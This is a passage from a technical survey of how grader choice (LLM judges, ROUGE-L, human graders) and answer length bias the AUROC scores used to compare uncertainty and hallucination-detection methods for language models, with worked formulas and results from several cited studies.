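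Support is the right standard for some tasks. Summaries, and answers that a system must base on supplied documents, should contain only information from their sources. For open questions with one-word references, however, this standard penalises correct answers for adding information. Valjakka and colleagues argue that most graders in the uncertainty literature in effect apply it, including ROUGE-L, embedding similarity and the same-meaning prompt given to GPT-4.

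Human graders follow different rules too. Those in the study by Santilli and colleagues could not use their own knowledge, so they should have accepted "Paris, founded in 1887". A kappa measured against one set of human grades therefore does not carry over to another.

### A test with seven judges

Valjakka and colleagues picked 300 questions to measure how much the criterion matters: 100 from TriviaQA, 101 from HotpotQA (which requires combining facts from several documents) and 99 from TruthfulQA (which invites common misconceptions). Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered all 300.

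One person graded all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person graded 300 of them, and the two agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.88). Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, where kappa was 0.69. The first grader rejected 72% of the HotpotQA answers and about 30% of the others.

Seven models then served as judges, each with three prompts. The first prompt defines a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and forbids outside knowledge. The second contains the factual criterion, a warning that absence from the reference is not contradiction, and a five-question decision tree. The third adds special cases, such as questions whose reference answer is "unknown".

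The table shows the change from the first prompt to the second. The last two columns add up the errors on all three models' answers, out of the 499 answers the human grader accepted and the 401 they rejected.

| Judge | Kappa, Llama answers | Kappa, Gemma answers | Kappa, Mistral answers | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
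| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
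| Llama 3 8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

A capable judge given an unsuitable criterion can do worse than a measure of word overlap. With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, so an AUROC computed from those grades would compare only three accepted answers with the rest. GPT-5.4 with this prompt agreed with people less than ROUGE-L did on every model's answers, even when Valjakka and colleagues chose ROUGE-L's threshold on separate data.

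Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, and Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why. Read literally, the first prompt requires a judge to reject most answers with added detail, and GPT-5.4 graded roughly that way. Opus 4.7 apparently applied something close to factual correctness under both prompts. Because nobody graded the answers by hand for support, the study cannot show which model followed the first prompt more accurately. It does show that two strong models can apply different standards when given the same prompt, so experimenters cannot infer the standard from the prompt alone.

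For GPT-5-mini, kappa improved in all nine combinations of dataset and answering model. The largest gain was on Mistral's TriviaQA answers, where kappa rose from 0.04 to 0.60. The third prompt brought no consistent further gain.

Llama 3 8B was the exception among the judges, because the second prompt improved its grades on Gemma's answers but worsened them on Mistral's and its own. It wrongly rejected only two of Mistral's answers but accepted 117 of the 153 wrong ones. All seven judges, including Llama 3 8B, had passed a check of six simple made-up cases, one for each kind of answer the rules distinguish. Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that a small judge will grade real answers well.

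Adding judges does not necessarily help. With the first prompt, all seven judges made more false rejections than false acceptances, so a majority vote could preserve the shared error. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) similarly warn in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that judges may agree for the same wrong reason.

### The criterion or the longer prompt

The second prompt was much longer and more structured than the first, which could also explain the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more prompts, a structured version of the support criterion and a short version of the factual one. GPT-5-mini graded all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

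| Criterion | Prompt | Kappa | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | short | 0.409 | 266 | 13 |
| Support | structured | 0.305 | 317 | 15 |
| Factual correctness | short | 0.714 | 60 | 67 |
| Factual correctness | structured | 0.739 | 56 | 60 |

Switching from the support criterion to the factual one raised kappa by 0.31 with the short prompts and by 0.43 with the structured ones. Adding structure to the factual prompt raised kappa by only 0.025, and the confidence interval extended down to zero. Adding it to the support prompt lowered kappa by 0.10, perhaps because the decision tree made the judge apply the unsuitable criterion more consistently. The short factual prompt states the essential rule in one sentence: "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

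Both support prompts forbid outside knowledge, but to apply the factual criterion, a judge must know or guess whether an added detail is true. This reliance on the judge's own knowledge may explain why false acceptances rose for every judge in the main experiment. It also matters when the judge and the uncertainty method use the same model, because they may share its misconceptions.

The rerun also shows how repeatable the grades are. On Llama's answers, GPT-5-mini with the same structured factual prompt had a kappa of 0.756 in the main experiment and 0.811 in the rerun, so differences of a few hundredths between judges mean little.

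### Removing the added detail

A more direct test changed the answers instead of the prompt. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both human graders had accepted and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the part that answered the question, without adding, reordering or rewording anything. People then checked each shortened answer without seeing the reference or the judge's grade, and excluded two in which the deletion had gone wrong.

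Shortening cut the remaining 138 answers from an average of 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini graded both versions with the original support prompt. Its false-rejection rate was 52.9% (73 answers) on the long versions and 23.2% (32 answers) on the short ones. Forty-five answers changed from rejected to accepted, and four changed the other way.

One of the 45 was a reply from Mistral, Gemma or Llama to a question about which city the River Yarra flows through. The model correctly named Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria, Australia. GPT-5-mini rejected the full reply but accepted the shortened one.

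Added detail therefore caused many of the false rejections, though deleting it also shortens the answer, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. It also does not explain why the judge still rejected the 32 short answers. Requiring a boxed final answer, as Ren and colleagues did, achieves much the same reduction without a second model, if the answering model follows the format.

### Limits of the study

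All error counts depend on one person's grades, because Valjakka and colleagues used the second person's grades only to measure reliability and did not settle disagreements between the two before comparing the judges. The graders could also use AI tools to help check facts, though not as the only basis for a grade. Using these tools might have brought the human grades closer to the judges'. Nobody recorded how often a grader had to look beyond the reference.

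The second prompt closely follows the human graders' rules, so some of the gain in kappa is to be expected. The gain shows that matching the graders' criterion matters, but not that this criterion suits every test.

The questions were all in English and had short reference answers, and the three answering models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, 192 of them from TruthfulQA. With the second prompt, GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.80 on complete answers and 0.53 on the cut-off ones. The second human grader's agreement with the first fell much less, from 0.83 to 0.75. Larger models with a higher length limit might produce fewer cut-off answers, or longer answers with more details to check.

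### Refusals

Every grader also needs a rule for answers such as "I don't know". The formulas above accept them under both criteria, because a refusal makes no claim that could be false or unsupported. Valjakka and colleagues do the same in their human grades, where "I am not sure" is not a hallucination. They also accept vague answers if they contain no specific error and do not contradict the reference. Their "accepted" class therefore includes more than the answers a user would call correct.

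Papers differ in how they treat refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as wrong, although its judge has a separate "refuse" label for them. Li and colleagues drop abstentions before computing AUROC. In one of the worked examples in their prompt, the accepted answer is "Unknown" and the model replies that it lacks the data. They classify this reply as an abstention, although it also matches the accepted answer.

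These rules can change the AUROC considerably. The six invented answers from the first section gave semantic entropy an AUROC of 0.78. Suppose the model also gets a seventh question and replies "I don't know" in all ten samples. Because the samples all mean the same thing, their semantic entropy is zero, the lowest possible uncertainty.

| Treatment of the refusal | Example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
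| Counted as wrong | *The Illusion of Progress* | 0.63 |
| Excluded | Li and colleagues | 0.78 |
| Accepted | Valjakka and colleagues | 0.83 |

When a model consistently refuses a question it can't answer, the method loses credit if the grader counts the refusal as wrong and gains credit if the grader counts it as correct. This can matter in practice, since Llama 3.1 8B refused 19% of the NQ-Open questions when Janiak and colleagues put examples in the prompt.

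Confidence estimators are usually used to decide which answers to withhold, so it makes sense to exclude questions the model declined to answer. But this removes different questions for different models, often the hardest ones, so two models may no longer be tested on the same set.

Ren and colleagues separate refusals from attempted answers before grading. They instruct the model to put a fixed phrase or marker in the box when it cannot answer, and a simple program checks for it. The judge therefore doesn't decide what counts as a refusal, but it still receives any refusal worded differently as an attempted answer, and would normally mark it wrong.

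## When grading errors only blur a comparison and when they reverse it

None of the graders described so far agreed with people on every answer, so an AUROC computed from automatic grades usually differs from the true one. The ranking of uncertainty methods can also change, depending on which answers the grader gets wrong as well as how many.

Suppose a judge garbles its verdict on one in twenty correct answers, regardless of content, and the program counts each garbled verdict as a rejection. These errors are independent of the uncertainty score, so the wrongly rejected answers have the same spread of scores as the other correct answers. When ROUGE-L rejects correct answers that are long sentences, however, the errors are correlated with the score, because sequence probability falls as answers get longer and the rejected answers therefore tend to have high uncertainty scores.

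Grading errors must be independent of the method's scores among the truly correct answers and, separately, among the truly wrong ones. Whether this holds depends on both the grader and the method, since the same errors can be independent of a model's stated confidence but correlated with sequence probability.

### Independent errors

An AUROC based on automatic grades compares each answer the grader accepted with each answer it rejected. Let A be the true AUROC, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of accepted answers that are truly correct, and NPV (negative predictive value) the share of rejected answers that are truly wrong. In an appendix, Santilli and colleagues sort the pairs of accepted and rejected answers into four kinds.

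| Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Share of pairs | Chance that the accepted answer has the lower uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | PPV · NPV | A |
| correct | correct | PPV · (1 − NPV) | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − PPV) · NPV | 0.5 |
| wrong | correct | (1 − PPV) · (1 − NPV) | 1 − A |

The last column follows from independence. If both answers are truly correct, the grader's mistake says nothing about which has the lower score, so the chance is one half. If the grader got both answers wrong, the pair counts backwards. Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and simplifying gives

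measured AUROC − 0.5 = (A − 0.5) · (PPV + NPV − 1)

Independent errors therefore pull every method's score towards 0.5 by the same factor. The methods keep the same order in expectation as long as PPV + NPV is greater than 1, which holds whenever the grader accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones.

In their main text, Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in this case, but in their appendix they correctly describe its values as biased towards 0.5. The measured AUROC is unbiased only in the sense that the errors don't favour one method over another.

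The next table shows the factor that the formula gives for the grades Valjakka and colleagues collected for 900 answers. The calculation assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for some of these graders.

| Grader | PPV | NPV | Factor | True 0.90 becomes | True 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, cut-off 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L, best thresholds | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
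| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Grading errors lower the measured AUROC of good methods the most, because their true AUROC is furthest from 0.5. With the entailment model, the measured AUROC would fall by 0.28 for a method with a true AUROC of 0.90 and stay the same for a method that guesses at random.

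The gaps between methods shrink as well, but sampling error does not. With 100 answers, half of them correct, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04. A true gap of 0.10 would be fairly clear despite that error, but chance could easily reverse the 0.03 gap that remains under the entailment model. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many questions, so if a grader halves the gap, an experimenter needs roughly four times as many questions to detect it.

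The result predates its use for language models. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) showed that one can train a classifier to maximize AUROC using corrupted labels, without knowing the error rates. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) tested the principle on 100 simulated scoring functions of varying quality, with a noise level of 0.1. The noisy AUROC rose linearly with the clean AUROC, so the functions kept their order. With mean average precision, another ranking measure, they kept it only approximately.

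### When most answers are correct or most are wrong

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for a grader that flips each grade with probability p:

measured AUROC = A · (1 − 2p) + p

This agrees with the formula above if half the answers are correct, because PPV and NPV then both equal 1 − p. Their derivation assumes balanced classes, though only the appendix mentions this. With unbalanced classes the formula can be far too optimistic.

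If 100 of 1,000 answers are correct and a grader flips 10% of its grades at random, it accepts 90 of the correct answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so PPV is only 0.5. It rejects 810 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, so NPV is 0.988. The factor, PPV + NPV − 1, is then 0.488, and a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes about 0.70. The simpler formula gives 0.82.

| Share of answers that are correct | PPV | NPV | A true 0.90 becomes |
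|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

The same values apply, with PPV and NPV swapped, when 75%, 90% or 95% of the answers are correct. Accuracy this high is common on easier datasets. In experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, judges marked 92% to 96% of instruction-tuned models' SQuAD answers correct. At 95% accuracy, even a 5% flip rate turns a true AUROC of 0.90 into 0.70, whereas the simpler formula predicts 0.86.

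The appendix by Santilli and colleagues can lead a reader to the same mistake because it uses TPR and TNR for what other authors call PPV and NPV. TPR normally means the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and TNR the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In the example with 1,000 answers, both rates are 0.9, and putting them into the formula gives 0.82 again.

Independent grading errors are guaranteed to preserve the order of two scores only when both are measured on the same set of answers, because the factor depends on the fraction of answers that are correct. Suppose a method has a true AUROC of 0.80 on a language model that is right half the time, and 0.85 on one that is right a tenth of the time. If 10% of the grades are flipped, the measured AUROCs are 0.74 and 0.67, so the method seems to work better on the first model.

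Averaging over datasets can cause a similar reversal between methods. Suppose perplexity leads semantic entropy by 0.04 on a dataset where half the answers are correct, and trails it by 0.05 on a dataset where a tenth are correct. Semantic entropy has the higher true average. Flipping 10% of the grades shrinks perplexity's lead to 0.032 and its deficit to 0.024, so perplexity now has the higher average, even though the order within each dataset is unchanged.

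### How correlated errors reverse the order

An invented test with eight answers and two uncertainty methods shows the difference between the two kinds of error. One method scores each answer by its length in words, and the other by some measure of meaning.

| Truth | Length | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 2 | 0.10 |
| correct | 3 | 0.40 |
| correct | 12 | 0.20 |
| correct | 14 | 0.30 |
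| wrong | 1 | 0.35 |
| wrong | 4 | 0.60 |
| wrong | 11 | 0.70 |
| wrong | 15 | 0.80 |

Length orders 8 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The semantic score orders 15 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.94.

Now suppose the grader accepts no wrong answers but rejects two of the four correct ones. It could reject any of six pairs, and in each case it is right on six of the eight answers and has a kappa of 0.50.

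| Lengths of the rejected correct answers | AUROC of length | AUROC of semantic score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 14 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 14 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 12 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 2 and 14 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 12 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.79 |

A grader that chose at random which two answers to misgrade would produce the averages, which exactly match the formula for independent errors (PPV is 1 and NPV is 2/3, so the factor is 2/3). A grader that penalises length would produce the top row every time. Length would then beat the semantic score, although length carries no information about correctness.

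With more questions, the random grader's errors would even out and the results would settle near the averages. If the grader rejects long answers, more questions would only make the wrong order look more certain.

A single run of a random grader produces one set of grades, and the experimenter scores every method against that set. Ielanskyi and colleagues make this point about LLM judges whose grades vary from run to run. If an experimenter grades once and keeps the result, random noise acts like a fixed distortion, which can affect some methods more than others.

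The four kinds of pairs explain the reversal. In the top row, two thirds of the pairs contain an accepted correct answer and a rejected wrong one, and the rest contain an accepted correct answer and a rejected correct one.

| Kind of pair | Share | In order, length | In order, semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct answer accepted, wrong answer rejected | 2/3 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| correct answer accepted, correct answer rejected | 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
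| All pairs | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The semantic score still does better than length on the legitimate pairs. Length overtakes it on pairs that should not be in the comparison, which consist of two correct answers, one of which the grader rejects. In every such pair, the rejected answer is the longer one, so length ranks these pairs perfectly. Length also improves on the legitimate pairs, from 0.50 to 0.75, because the grader rejects the two long correct answers that length had ranked badly.

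Ielanskyi and colleagues have their own decomposition for errors that depend on the answer. It separates pairs with two right grades from pairs with two wrong grades, but assigns 0.5 to pairs with exactly one wrong grade, based on a symmetry argument. In this example, that value is correct for the semantic score but not for length. Their formula gives the correct 0.75 for the semantic score but 0.67 instead of 0.83 for length, so it misses the reversal.

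They checked the decomposition on random synthetic data with true AUROCs of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and found almost no bias. This check would not expose the problem if the simulated errors were unrelated to the scores within each class. The four-term version by Santilli and colleagues assumes this independence only when they apply it to independent errors, so it is safer to use.

Anyone who has human grades for some of the answers can test directly whether the grader's errors are correlated with a method's uncertainty scores. Among the answers that people marked correct, they can use AUROC to measure how well the scores separate those the grader accepted from those it rejected, then do the same for the answers that people marked wrong. If either AUROC is well away from 0.5, they are correlated.

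### Which mistakes help a method

Ilia and Aziz work out the effect of a grading error one pair of answers at a time. For example, they compare a correct answer X that the grader wrongly rejected with any other answer Y.

| Answer Y | With the true grades | With the automatic grades |
|---|---|---|
| correct, accepted | the pair does not count | Y should have the lower uncertainty |
| wrong, rejected | X should have the lower uncertainty | the pair does not count |
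| wrong, accepted | X should have the lower uncertainty | Y should have the lower uncertainty |

In every row, the method gains if Y has the lower uncertainty and loses if X does. When Y has the lower uncertainty, the method gets credit in the first row for a pair that should not count, avoids a penalty in the second, and has a mistake counted as a success in the third. A wrongly rejected answer therefore helps a method that was very uncertain about it and hurts one that was confident. A wrongly accepted answer has the opposite effect.

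A grader can both help and harm the same method. If it errs mostly on obscure questions, where the method is also uncertain, its false rejections raise the method's AUROC and its false acceptances lower it. The net effect depends on which error is more common, and neither accuracy nor kappa shows this.

Ilia and Aziz found such differences among their three best graders for Llama 8B's answers to trivia questions. The three graders, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1 and the judges Llama 8B and GPT-5.4-mini, matched the human grades about equally well. But ROUGE-L's errors seemed to harm stated confidence more than the judges' errors did, while for semantic entropy ROUGE-L's errors roughly cancelled out. Ilia and Aziz judged this from scatter plots and did not calculate a net effect for each method, so their result is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a measurement of its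 size.

Santilli and colleagues claim more generally that the measured AUROC will be higher than the true one if the grader tends to wrongly accept the answers a method is confident about, and lower in the opposite case. Their inequalities don't fully support the first claim. They show only that the measured value will be higher than it would be with independent errors. Since independent errors would have lowered it, the measured value could still be below the true one.

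Grading errors that correlate with a method's scores make it look better than it is only if the correlation outweighs the errors' general tendency to move AUROC towards 0.5. They can't make a perfect method look better, because its AUROC is already 1. Suppose such a method gives the correct answers uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the grader wrongly accepts the answers at 0.5 and 0.7. The measured AUROC falls to 11/12, or about 0.92, even though the method is on average more confident in those two answers than in the other two wrong ones.

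Grading errors sometimes raise a method's AUROC. On Qwen 7B's trivia answers, Ilia and Aziz measured an AUROC of 0.67 for predictive entropy with human grades and an average of 0.96 with their least accurate graders. Errors independent of the entropy would have lowered the AUROC. Chance probably contributed, since there were only 100 answers, but a rise of 0.29 is hard to explain unless the errors were correlated with the entropy.

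### How much damage a given number of errors can do

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, calculated how far e wrong grades among N answers can shift an AUROC. They did so to justify building a benchmark from tasks such as matrix multiplication, where a program can check each part of the answer exactly. Both of their results assume that half the answers are correct. If the errors fall at random, the expected shift is

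average shift ≈ (e/N) · |2A − 1|

This is the formula of Ielanskyi and colleagues in another form, with e/N in place of p. A simulation with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% agreed with it. At 10%, a perfect method would measure 0.90. If the errors instead fall on the answers where they do most harm, the limit is

largest shift ≤ 2e/N

The second limit does not depend on A, because even a mediocre method may have given its highest confidence to a correct answer. That answer ranks above every wrong answer, and if the grader rejects it, the method loses credit for all of those comparisons.

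With 1,000 answers and 50 wrong grades, a method with a true AUROC of 0.90 would lose 0.04 on average and at most 0.10. Wrong grades can raise one method's AUROC and lower another's, so the gap between them could change by as much as 0.20. Grading that is 95% accurate therefore doesn't guarantee the correct order of two methods whose AUROCs differ by less than 0.20. Most comparisons should change by much less, because real grading errors aren't selected to do the most harm.

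Grading errors again have a larger effect when the data is unbalanced. By the reasoning Amit and colleagues use, one false rejection can lower a method's score by up to about 1/n₁, where n₁ is the number of correct answers. That is 0.002 if 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, and 0.01 if only 100 are.

Some correlated errors are less dangerous than others. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied labels whose error rate varies from item to item. Let η be the probability that an answer of a certain kind is correct, ρ₁ the probability that the grader rejects it if it is correct, and ρ₀ the probability that the grader accepts it if it is wrong. The probability that the grader accepts the answer is then

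η̄ = (1 − ρ₁) · η + ρ₀ · (1 − η)

The best possible uncertainty method ranks answers by η, their probability of being correct, but the method with the best measured AUROC ranks them by η̄, their probability of being accepted by the grader. These rankings can differ sharply when the grader penalises length. Suppose the grader never accepts wrong answers. A long answer with η = 0.9 and a probability ρ₁ = 0.8 of being rejected if correct has η̄ = 0.18, while a short answer with η = 0.5 and ρ₁ = 0.05 has η̄ = 0.475. The method with the best measured AUROC therefore ranks the short answer higher, even though the long one is much more likely to be correct.

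Menon and colleagues proved that the two rankings agree if errors are most frequent where η is close to 0.5 and become rarer as η approaches 0 or 1, subject to a further condition on the difference between ρ₁ and ρ₀. They consider this a reasonable model of human labelling, since people make more mistakes on hard cases. It would also fit a judge that errs only on borderline answers, but it does not fit word overlap, which rejects plainly correct sentences because they are long.

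Even where the condition holds, the guarantee covers the best possible method, not every pair of imperfect ones. For an imperfect method, the proof limits how far its true AUROC can be from the best. If half the answers are correct, the grader accepts half, and neither error rate ever exceeds 20%, a method with a measured AUROC 0.06 below the best attainable has a true AUROC at most 0.10 below the best. Grading errors could still reverse the order of two methods within that range.

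Researchers in other fields have the same problem when they evaluate a classifier or a medical test against an imperfect reference. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* notes that independent errors commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors can make it look better, particularly if the classifier and reference are based on the same process. Solving the formula for the true value does not fix the problem when errors are correlated. In the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly under that condition.

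An uncertainty method for language models normally doesn't use the grade, and the grader doesn't use the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues therefore conclude that any correlation between grading errors and uncertainty scores must come from some property of the question or answer that both causes grading errors and affects the score. They mention rare words as one candidate. An unusual but correct word lowers both the probability that the model assigns to its answer and the answer's overlap with the reference. Sequence probability would then get credit for detecting an error even though the grader had marked a correct answer wrong.

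## Answer length as a shared source of error

Rare words are one property that might link grading errors to uncertainty scores. Researchers have measured such a link for answer length. Sequence probability and ROUGE-L F1, for example, both fall as answers get longer. Santilli and colleagues consider length the most severe shared bias and say it already affects benchmarks.

Wrong answers also tend to be longer than correct ones. A method whose scores depend on length can therefore have a higher AUROC because it predicts the grader's mistakes as well as the language model's, and the AUROC alone does not show how much comes from each.

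### How length enters the scores

Entropies computed from sequence probabilities also depend on answer length, but the direction of the effect varies with the formula. One common estimate of predictive entropy averages −log p over the samples, so it rises as answers get longer. Santilli and colleagues instead sum −p · log p, a term that peaks when p is about 0.37 and falls towards zero as p gets smaller. Ten samples with a probability of 0.1 each give 2.30, while ten longer samples with a probability of 0.01 each give 0.46, so the longer answers look more certain.

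Answer length still affects semantic entropy when the method uses each group's share of the samples instead. Two long answers that both name Darwin but add different details fail the two-way entailment test, so they end up in separate groups.

Perplexity averages over tokens, which removes the automatic penalty for long answers but can create a bias in their favor.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
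|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Wallace wrote On the Origin of Species | 0.40, 0.80, 0.90, then 0.99 four times | 0.28 | 1.20 |

The second answer is wrong, and the model was unsure of the only word that matters. It still has the lower perplexity, and so counts as the more certain of the two, because perplexity averages over all the words and the other six were easy to predict.

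Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues found this overcorrection in real outputs (*UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, 2025). They had Llama 3.1 8B respond to 2,000 items from each of several translation, summarization and mathematics datasets, then fitted a straight line to uncertainty against length. Uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length, while perplexity and mean token entropy (the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the answer) fell.

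Averaging does not always overcorrect, however. *The Illusion of Progress* reports these Pearson correlations between detection scores and answer length, where 1 and −1 indicate a perfect linear relationship:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 |
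| eRank | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Perplexity rises with length for one model and falls for the other, so no single adjustment would suit both. EigenScore and eRank have high correlations with length for both models. eRank estimates how many dimensions an answer's hidden states effectively occupy. That number cannot exceed the number of hidden states, so a longer answer can score higher.

### The same answers under different graders

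Santilli and colleagues tested whether these dependences change the outcome of a comparison. They applied eight uncertainty methods to answers from four models (Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B) on TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA. The methods included sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and trained probes. They computed each method's AUROC under seven graders, changing nothing else. As a baseline, they also used answer length, in tokens or characters, as an uncertainty score.

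The ranking of the methods changed with the grader, and sequence probability, perplexity and the probes moved most. Answer length alone was competitive with the real methods under the overlap and embedding graders but came last under AlignScore and the prompted judge. The ranking was more stable across AlignScore, the prompted judge and ROUGE-L recall, the three graders that agreed best with people.

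Two other measurements point to length as the cause. The scores of several uncertainty methods rose or fell significantly with length. On answers where all of Santilli and colleagues' human graders agreed, ROUGE-L F1 favored short sentences, while AlignScore separated correct from wrong answers regardless of length. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the same bias may explain why LM-Polygraph, a 2023 benchmark, ranked sequence probability so highly.

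The evidence is correlational because the experiment did not manipulate answer length. It also doesn't show that judges are unaffected by length. GPT-5-mini, for instance, accepted many answers only after Valjakka and colleagues cut the added detail.

### Why length did better in another study

Janiak and colleagues also used length as a baseline, and it stayed competitive when an LLM graded the answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. "Mean length" is the average length of ten sampled answers.

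| Examples in prompt, model | Length, ROUGE-L | Length, judge | Mean length, judge | Semantic entropy, ROUGE-L | Semantic entropy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Llama | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| None, Mistral | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Five, Llama | 0.692 | 0.671 | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.773 |
| Five, Mistral | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.750 | 0.732 |

The two studies mostly agree when the prompt contains no examples. Length ranked first of nine measures for both models under ROUGE-L, but fell to sixth for Llama and fourth for Mistral under the judge. The studies disagree most clearly for Mistral with five examples, where mean length scored 0.713, second to semantic entropy at 0.732. The length of a single answer, which is closer to the baseline in the other study, scored 0.693.

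The prompts could explain much of the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for single sentences, which leaves little room for length to vary except through wording. Janiak and colleagues showed the model short examples, so a model that knows the answer can reply in one word, and a longer reply may be a sign that it is elaborating or declining to answer.

The examples raised the judge-based AUROC of length for both models, but probably for different reasons. Llama's rose on NQ-Open (0.616 to 0.686) and SQuAD (0.622 to 0.687), where its refusals also became much more frequent, and fell on TriviaQA (0.691 to 0.640), where it seldom refused. Refusals count as wrong in this study, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a correct answer such as "Paris". On NQ-Open, refusals made up about 27% of Llama's wrong answers. If every refusal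 were longer than every correct answer, an AUROC of only 0.57 on the remaining wrong answers would be enough to produce the reported 0.686.

Refusals can't explain Mistral's result on TriviaQA. The model refused only 11 of 3,842 questions, yet the AUROC of length rose from 0.673 to 0.729 when examples were added.

The two studies also compared different sets of methods. Janiak and colleagues included some weak detectors, one of which had an average AUROC of only 0.52 for Llama without examples, while Santilli and colleagues included probes trained on graded answers. An AUROC of 0.64 could therefore rank last in one study and fourth in the other. Neither group tried the other's prompt, so the prompt remains a plausible explanation that nobody has tested directly.

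### Repeating the same sentences

To isolate the effect of length on ROUGE, Janiak and colleagues duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding information. The ROUGE-based AUROC rose each time.

| Dataset | Original | Repeated once | Twice | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
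| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The formula for ROUGE-L shows how this can happen. At a threshold of 0.3, an answer graded against a one-word reference can have at most five words and still pass. If every sentence appears twice, the original answer can have at most two words, and if every sentence appears five times, only one. Repetition thus makes the grade depend on whether the original answer was extremely short, so a detector that tracks length predicts the grade better.

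The paper doesn't name the detector it scored, but it was probably perplexity, because the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match Mistral's zero-shot perplexity results. The starting value for SQuAD, 0.842, doesn't match. Perplexity scored 0.516 there, and no other detector in the paper's AUROC tables scored 0.842.

Janiak and colleagues also seem to have scored each detector in whichever direction worked better. Mistral's perplexity falls with answer length and ROUGE-L marks long answers wrong, so perplexity should have an AUROC below 0.5 under ROUGE-L. Yet its AUROC on NQ-Open is 0.852. None of the 216 AUROCs that the paper lists by dataset is below 0.5, although a dozen lie between 0.50 and 0.52. If the direction was chosen this way, some of the AUROCs in the repetition test may treat *low* perplexity as a sign of error, when an uncertainty method is supposed to treat high perplexity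 as the sign.

The test still shows that changing only answer length can raise a ROUGE-based AUROC. Janiak and colleagues report the repeated answers only under ROUGE, so the test doesn't show how length affects AUROC when a judge grades the answers.

### The real signal in length

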